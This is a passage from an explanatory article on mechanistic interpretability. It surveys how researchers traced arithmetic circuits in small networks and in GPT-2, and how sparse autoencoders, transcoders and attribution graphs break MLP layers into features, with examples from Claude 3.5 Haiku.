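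In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 59, with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally so that it couldn't help with the multiplication. The numbers still formed circles in the embeddings, but the MLP layer received only the midpoint between the two numbers' points.

The midpoint's direction is half the sum of the two angles, or exactly opposite to that. In both cases, doubling the direction gives the angle of the answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the midpoints for each answer lie in a pair of opposite slices of the circle. They call the method that Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints look like this:

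| Numbers | Answer | Direction of midpoint | Direction doubled | Distance from centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 45° | 90° | 0.97 |
| 6 and 9 | 3 | 225° | 90° | 0.71 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 225° | 90° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | none | 0 |

Doubling an angle is much easier for a ReLU layer than multiplying two inputs. For any angle $t$, $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$. Four neurons are therefore enough for a rough version of each coordinate. The midpoint's distance from the centre carries over to the output, so each frequency contributes

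$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

to the logit of $c$.

The extra factor is a weakness because numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. There are no exactly opposite pairs when the modulus is odd, as 59 is, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to classify. The network mostly solves this by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 100% when they kept six.

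When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%. They also mixed the fixed attention with ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

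Many networks didn't use either algorithm in its standard form. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these solutions for future work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task. The earlier solutions it reviews are varied. For example, one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and one-layer transformers used far fewer.

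### An MLP layer as an approximate integral

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons do this together. They trained the same kind of network, with fixed attention and 512 neurons, and found that most neurons each respond almost entirely to one frequency.

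Each neuron has a phase $\phi_i$, which determines the midpoint direction that activates it most. Its output weights form a wave over the possible answers, with the same frequency and a phase very close to $2\phi_i$. If $s = w(a+b)/2$, and we leave out the midpoint's distance from the centre, the neurons of one frequency contribute

$$\sum_i m_i\, \text{ReLU}(\cos(s+\phi_i))\,\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$$

to the logit of $c$, where $m_i$ is the strength of neuron $i$. The phases are spread around the whole circle, so this sum approximates an integral, which has an exact solution:

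$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}(\cos(s+\phi))\,\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This works because a ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, and the resulting shape contains a wave of twice the frequency. Multiplying by $\cos(wc+2\phi)$ and summing over all phases cancels everything except the double-frequency wave.

A standard way to estimate an integral is to cover the area under the curve with rectangles and add up their areas. Here each neuron corresponds to one rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at $\phi_i$ and whose width is $m_i$. With 16 neurons of equal strength and evenly spaced phases, the rectangles for $a + b = 0$ and $c = 0$ would add up to 0.693, while the exact integral is 0.667. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the neurons with frequency 12 have phases 0.054 radians apart on average, so there are about 116 of them.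 Across the network's four frequencies, the average error was 3% to 5% of the integral's size.

For each frequency, the integral replaces more than a hundred neurons with one formula. Without it, the only way to state what the neurons compute together is to run them on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The formula's error can also be bounded without trying every pair. The curve's slope is at most 2, so at a distance $\delta$ from $\phi_i$ the rectangle's height is off by at most $2\delta$. Adding up these worst cases takes a single pass over the neurons, and the resulting bound holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. A second term covers the small differences between the output phases and $2\phi_i$.

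Yip and colleagues proved in this way that, for the absolute-value part of the ReLU, the error is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. (The rest of the ReLU is linear and can be summarised separately.) Always predicting zero would give an error of 100%, so the bound shows that the explanation captures something about the layer. But the bound is more than ten times the actual error, partly because the proof can't account for overestimates and underestimates that cancel out.

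One result seemed to contradict the pizza account. For the network's complete logits, the clock formula fitted better than the pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave in each neuron's input, at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which helps the right answer most when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, exactly where the pizza algorithm fails. A network can therefore use the pizza algorithm and still have logits that look like the clock's, so fitting a formula to the outputs isn't enough to identify the algorithm.

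The integral account fits most of these networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In those 100, the integral approximation had an error below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

GPT-2 small wasn't trained specifically to compare numbers, but it can do so in some sentences. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave it prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. On average, the model's total probability for later years was 81.7 percentage points higher than for the other two-digit years.

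Hanna and colleagues used path patching, the method used to find the indirect-object circuit, to find the components responsible. They gave selected components the same sentence but with a starting year ending in 01. A component that normally boosts years after 32 would then boost years after 01, including many wrong answers.

The circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from 0). The heads attend to the "32" and pass it on to the end of the sentence, where they raise the logit of 32. The MLP layers use this information to raise the logits of later years. Projected onto the vocabulary, the outputs of layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of all years after the starting year, while layer 11 mostly raises those of the first 50 or so. Layer 8 acts mainly through the other three layers. Patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 14%, whereas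 patching its paths through later MLP layers reduced it by 39%.

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving the real starting year only to it and "01" to the rest of the model. The probability difference was still 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When they swapped the inputs, the difference fell to −36.6 points, so the circuit is necessary as well as largely sufficient.

They then patched the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 one at a time. Most had almost no effect. The ten most important neurons together roughly reproduce the greater-than pattern. None of them does so alone, because a neuron's output weights always raise the logits of the same years, and its activation only changes by how much. Several neurons can produce the pattern by being active for different starting years. Suppose one neuron is active for starting years below 30 and raises the logits of years 30 to 59, and another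 is active for starting years below 60 and raises those of years 60 to 99. A starting year of 20 then raises everything from 30 upwards, while a starting year of 45 raises only 60 upwards. More neurons with other cutoffs would make the raised range follow the starting year more closely.

Hanna and colleagues couldn't say conclusively how the neurons get the right activations. The vectors that enter the MLP layers are ordered by starting year, which a comparison could seemingly use, but removing the dimensions that show this order made little difference. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs only lowered the probability difference to 64.7 points.

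The circuit also works on prompts about price ranges, where it retained 89% of the model's performance when Hanna and colleagues ablated every connection outside it. But GPT-2 also uses the circuit on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still predicts years after 32. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and a general rule, and they can't rule out that the MLP layers store a lookup table of which years follow each starting year. Researchers have since returned to this task with transcoders, which the next section covers.

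### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, add, subtract, multiply and divide in response to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activations at a time with those from a different calculation and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. From layer 16 onwards, a linear classifier could read the answer from the residual stream with high accuracy.

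The circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.96. To calculate it, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over arithmetic prompts, then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit. They rescaled the result so that the full model scored 1 and a model with every component averaged scored 0. A circuit can score high and still give the wrong answer. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is still 0.95. The averages also retain whatever all arithmetic prompts have in common, such as the fact that a number comes next.

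About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Around 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. Many of the important neurons follow simple rules. For example, one neuron in layer 24 activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the two operands and often writes information that later layers can use.

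Each rule is too broad to pick out the answer alone, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the score of every number from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, gets a boost from all three. Several ambiguous neurons can together identify "social security" in the same way.

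Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. Their criterion was fairly loose, as the prompts that activated a neuron only had to overlap by more than 60% with those the heuristic predicted. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

The contrast with the modular-addition networks may be smaller than it seems. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 repeats its response every 10 numbers, so one could also describe it as part of a wave with a period of 10. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a trigonometric account of how GPT-J adds, and GPT-J is one of the four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. They accept that periodic features play a role, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

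Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B depends on a much smaller group of neurons, 28 of the 14,336 (about 0.2%) in the MLP of layer 18. These neurons are organised by Fourier period, which is how far apart two numbers must be for a neuron's response to repeat. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features closely match one neuron, so single neurons like these may also turn up in transcoders, which are learned substitutes for an MLP layer.

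### Why these tasks may be unusually easy

These tasks use few enough numbers that researchers can try every input, or close to it. For addition, they can plot a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers on a square grid, where a rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" appears as a diagonal stripe. They can't draw an equivalent plot for a neuron that responds to legal text. Researchers also know the correct output in advance, and trigonometry gives them candidate algorithms to look for.

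Addition also follows a rule that applies to pairs the network has never seen. "Fact Finding" suggests that its attempt to explain how athletes' names lead to sports failed because there is no such rule for them. Training also favoured the general solution in the modular-addition networks. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the networks didn't grok without it or some other form of regularisation.

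The small networks also had little need for superposition. Nanda and colleagues' network had about 100 neurons for each frequency and nothing else to compute, whereas an MLP layer in a language model probably has more features than neurons. The integral account requires many neurons with the same frequency and well-spread phases. If those neurons also responded to unrelated features, the rectangles would no longer have predictable heights.

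Even in the language models, the researchers chose convenient cases. Hanna and colleagues left out years that GPT-2 reads as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues used only calculations that the model got right and in which each number and result was a single token. Yip and colleagues describe their approach as "highly labour intensive" and think it needs automated tools before it is practical for other networks.

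## How do sparse autoencoders and transcoders break an MLP layer into features?

Because features in superposition don't have neurons of their own, researchers have trained separate networks to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input, so it might explain the layer's computation as well as the result.

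### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with a single layer, whose MLP has 512 ReLU neurons. Let $a$ be the vector of all 512 activations at one token. The SAE approximates it by

$$\hat a = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (a - b) + c_i\big).$$

Each feature has an encoder vector $e_i$ and a bias $c_i$, which determine its activation $f_i$, and a direction $d_i$ of length 1 in the space of neuron activations. Training minimises

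$$\| a - \hat a \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active feature. Without the penalty, 512 features could copy the 512 neurons and reach zero error. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic script, so the label fits strong activations much better than weak ones. Subtracting the feature from the layer worsened the model's predictions of Arabic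 characters. The SAE had no information about the model's output during training, so the training objective could not have built in this effect.

No neuron responds to the same inputs as the feature. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

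One author scored a sample of 162 typical features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, since many neurons seem interpretable only at their highest activations. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis and anything above 8 was quite interpretable. Scores from a single rater who was also an author are limited evidence, but an automated test also favored the features. In that test, Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each unit and guessed which tokens the unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, with 50% expected by chance.

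The features also recur across models more reliably than neurons do. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the new model. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features found in a model with shuffled weights mostly detected single tokens, and the team couldn't make sense of the others, so the trained model's richer features don't come from the text alone.

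When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading these figures as percentages of the layer explained, because there may be a great many rare features that each contribute very little to the loss.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. With 512 features, the SAE had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the team had not thought to look for. With 16,384 it had many more. This is called feature splitting, and one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues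 conjecture that an ideal set of features exists and that small dictionaries summarise it. Splitting may instead have no natural stopping point, in which case a feature list partly reflects the dictionary size the researchers chose.

### Why an SAE doesn't explain the computation

An SAE on neuron activations starts from the point where the layer has already applied its nonlinearity. To see how an input produces a feature, we have to substitute the formula for each neuron:

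$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j e_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j) + \text{constant}\Big).$$

For the Arabic feature, that means dozens of neurons, each switching on and off at its own threshold, which is the same problem that stopped path expansion.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why the usual workarounds fall short. Patching or taking a derivative can measure how a feature before the layer affects a feature after it on a particular prompt, but the effect changes with the prompt. For example, in the AND neuron from the first section, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if $x_2$ is 1 and does nothing if $x_2$ is 0. Similarly, if a test on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, we still don't know whether English surnames would activate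 it too, or whether there are prompts where the Polish surname has no such effect. Averaging over many prompts measures the general effect but hides the effect on each one.

### Transcoders

A transcoder gets the same input $x$ as the MLP layer and computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Its training loss is

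$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector $e_i$ of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$. A transcoder has the same formula as an ordinary ReLU layer, with $e_i$ as input weights and $d_i$ as output weights, but it has many more units than the layer it imitates, and only a few are active at once.

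Suppose transcoders have replaced the MLP layers. The residual stream that enters a later layer is then a sum:

$$x' = \text{embedding} + \text{attention outputs} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i + \text{constants},$$

where $i$ runs over the features of all earlier transcoders. A later feature $j$ takes the dot product of this sum with its encoder vector $e'_j$. Because the dot product is linear, we can read off the contribution of each earlier feature to feature $j$ before the ReLU:

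$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{set by the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e'_j)}_{\text{set by the weights}} .$$

If $d_i \cdot e'_j$ is 0.4, an activation of 3 in feature $i$ adds 1.2 to feature $j$'s input and an activation of 0 adds nothing, but the 0.4 is the same for every prompt. Each feature still applies a nonlinearity to its own input, but the connections between features are linear if the normalisation factor is treated as a constant, as usual. Ordinary neurons have connections of the same form, $v_i \cdot w_j$, and transcoders provide them for learned features.

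Connections between tokens work similarly. If a head attends from position $t$ to position $s$ with weight $A_{ts}$, feature $i$ at $s$ contributes $z_i\, A_{ts}\,(e_j'^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_i)$ to feature $j$ at $t$. The factor in parentheses again depends only on learned weights, while $A_{ts}$ depends on the prompt.

Researchers can also apply a feature's encoder vector to the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of surnames. This method requires no text, so it avoids generalising from a feature's top 20 examples.

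### Are transcoders as good as SAEs?

Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They varied the penalty $\lambda$ and plotted the average number of active features against the rise in the model's loss when each network's output replaced the MLP's. At every size, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. Transcoders did this despite having the harder task, since an SAE receives as input the same output it must reconstruct. However, the learning rate may have favored transcoders, because the team chose it using them and lacked the computing power to tune it separately for SAEs.

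They also judged 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, again without knowing which was which. The SAE in this test was trained on the MLP's input.

| Verdict | Transcoder | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but apparently just one token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The features counted in the last row are also counted in the first. With samples of 50, a difference of three interpretable features means little, though the difference in single-token features is larger. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), a later and larger comparison, found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than SAE features trained on the same model and data.

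Paulo and colleagues also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map of the input:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b .$$

The skip term can reproduce whatever part of the MLP layer's behavior is linear, so the transcoder doesn't need features for it. Paulo and colleagues reported a lower reconstruction error with no loss of interpretability. The connections between features remain linear, but some of them now pass through $W_{\text{skip}}$, a dense matrix that no feature describes.

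### Reading circuits without reading the text

Dunefsky and colleagues ran "blind" case studies, in which they could use weights, activations and positions in the text but couldn't look at the tokens. They did this because a researcher who has already seen the examples that activate a feature most strongly may find whatever circuit fits them.

In one of them, they chose a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and a prompt where it was active at token 37. They found the earlier features that contributed most to it, then the strongest contributors to those, and so on. Features at token 37 traced back to semicolons. One at token 36 responded to years such as 1973, one at token 35 to surnames, and one at token 31 to an opening bracket. Before looking at the examples that activated the layer-8 feature most strongly, they guessed that it detects semicolons in academic citations. Those examples included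 "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Hanna and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small's greater-than task had left open how the neurons in layer 10 get the right activations. Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to this question. They ran the transcoder for that layer on 100 of the prompts about a war, one for each two-digit starting year, and picked out the features whose activations varied most. Each of the top three activates most strongly for starting years just before the years whose logits it raises. Using only the weights, they traced these features back through one attention head in layer 9 to first-layer features whose top tokens include two-digit numbers, even though the vocabulary has only 100 such tokens out of more than 50,000.

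Next they kept only the $k$ most variable features, or the $k$ most variable neurons, and zeroed the rest of the layer. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, while it took many more neurons to do as well. But the advantage ended abruptly when they added the 24th feature, which raises the logits of all years about equally and lowered performance. Removing that feature restored the transcoder's advantage, although this correction is only possible after seeing the result. Even the complete transcoder didn't quite match the original layer. So the account of a few features covering overlapping ranges of years describes the transcoder, and it applies to GPT-2 only as far as the transcoder matches the model.

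### Replacing every MLP layer at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers of a model together. They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, then

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

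A JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the error in $\hat y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty of $\lambda \tanh(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\, a_i)$ for each feature. The tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty barely increases when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger, whereas the SAE's penalty keeps growing with the activation.

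CLT features write to many layers because models often repeat the same information across layers. In many transformers the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information that stays the same size becomes a smaller share of it unless later layers keep amplifying it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. This makes the result far easier to read, but if the model does work through those steps, the CLT's computation differs from the model's. The next section discusses this problem of mechanistic faithfulness.

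Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in 2024.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

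Replacing a model's MLP layers with a CLT produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure isn't an average over ordinary text. The test is still demanding because an error in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Replacements that used a separate transcoder for each layer matched the original less often. Ameisen and colleagues also tried keeping the model's own neurons and zeroing their weaker activations, which did worse than either type of transcoder, though other researchers have since made a stronger case for using neurons.

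### Attribution graphs

A replacement that picks a different token half the time can't explain the original's answers directly. For any one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model in three steps:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP layer.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the CLT, holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values.
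3. At each layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction as a constant, called an error node.

The local model now gives exactly the same logits as the original model. The error nodes would guarantee this for any substitute, however bad, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is a good one.

With everything else frozen, the only nonlinearities left are those inside the features. A feature's input before its threshold is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

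$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t ,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ and $J_{\ell \to t}$ adds up every route through residual connections and frozen attention heads from there to the input of $t$. This is Dunefsky and colleagues' product again, with a sum because $s$ writes to several layers. An attribution graph has a node for every active feature, token embedding, error term and likely output token, and these contributions as its edges.

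Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length. For example, suppose an output token gets 60% of its input from a feature and 40% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a word in the prompt and half from another error node. The word's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the error nodes account for the remaining 0.7. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, which can still mean tens of thousands of edges. Researchers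 then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

The same calculation also measures the influence of error nodes. In one example graph, for a sentence of patent text that ends in "telephone", 61% of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt and the other 39% came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% came from the prompt, because longer chains give errors more places to enter. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each node whose inputs are mostly features, was nearly the same for the two, at 0.80 and 0.78.

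### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin.

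In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both the Texas features and the capital-name group feed a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the two-step explanation and the shortcut explanation aren't mutually exclusive.

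This account describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and observed how the other groups and the output changed. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the group for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas group. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

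In the most persuasive test, researchers replaced the intermediate step. They collected the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the answer depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The same kind of swap sometimes worked for places that aren't US states, but it required a stronger intervention.

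These interventions are only partly independent of the graph. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the researchers have to choose a range of layers to apply the change in. They compute the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance and hold them fixed. Within the range, a direct effect of one feature on another automatically agrees with the graph. The informative results are the effects in later layers, especially on the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range that gave the largest effect, and often had to push feature activations well below zero to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

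A fact that comes from a single lookup is harder to break into meaningful features. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the "Fact Finding" prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another ran from the name to features about basketball. The step from the name to basketball was much less clear. A feature in layer 1 already responded to "Michael Jordan", but the features involved in this step also included some for other celebrities and several polysemantic ones, such as one that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The transcoder split the lookup into pieces, but most of them weren't meaningful, much as Nanda and colleagues' suggestion about memorisation would predict.

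### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a better test of feature labels, since researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly which ones activate it. For "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. On the second path, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size of the sum but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, and 6 plus 6 ends in 2, so this explanation may be too simple.

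The feature for 6 and 9 is one of many that act as entries in an addition table, and there is a reason why such intermediate steps have to exist. Before its threshold, a feature adds up what it receives from each number, so its input has the form $p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A clean "the sum is 5" feature can't come from the two numbers in one step. It can come from a second layer that adds up table entries, and this is what the weights between features show: "ends in 5" gets input from "6 and 9", "7 and 8" and so on. The same limit applies to ordinary ReLU neurons. (A gated neuron multiplies two sums, so the argument doesn't cover it.)

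These results agree with Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" and also show how the heuristics connect. The researchers first labelled the features from examples of text and made numerous mistakes, which they found when they looked at the full set of sums. For example, they had taken the feature for 6 and 9 to mean that the sum ends in 5. Most features have to be labelled from examples, and nobody can run a comparable check on features such as those for harmful requests.

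### Connections that are never used

A graph covers only one prompt. The part of a connection that depends only on the weights was supposed to hold for every prompt, but this is where the method has worked least well. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many were to features unrelated to games.

Interference between the millions of features that share the residual stream creates some large connections that have no effect. A connection has no effect if its two features are never active on the same text. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the extremely large positive connections joined features that were never active together.

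One remedy is to weight each connection by how often its features are active together:

$$V^{*}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij},$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the raw connection from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The list for the game feature then made much more sense. But the correction also promoted some connections whose raw weights were tiny, so the ranking owes a good deal to which features occur together in text and not only to the weights. It also misses inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, and the formula gives their connection a weight of zero. Restricting the analysis to a narrow domain works better, as it did for addition.

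### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs show only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic estimated that understanding one graph takes a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words.

Some failures come from the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled words and erratic capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could see the features involved in the refusal but not what had activated them. A CLT trained on ordinary text should do worst on unusual prompts like this one, which are also among the prompts researchers would most like to understand.

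Feature splitting makes a graph hard to generalise even when the errors are small. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the CLT grew. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one would otherwise cover. The broader feature might then respond to US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Researchers can work around these problems one prompt at a time by grouping features into supernodes, but the choice of which features belong together is subjective. A smaller CLT splits features less but also captures less of the model.

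By default, a graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains what the model does. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers, one has to find what suppressed the "unable to answer" features, which the graph doesn't show. The researchers found these features by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin".

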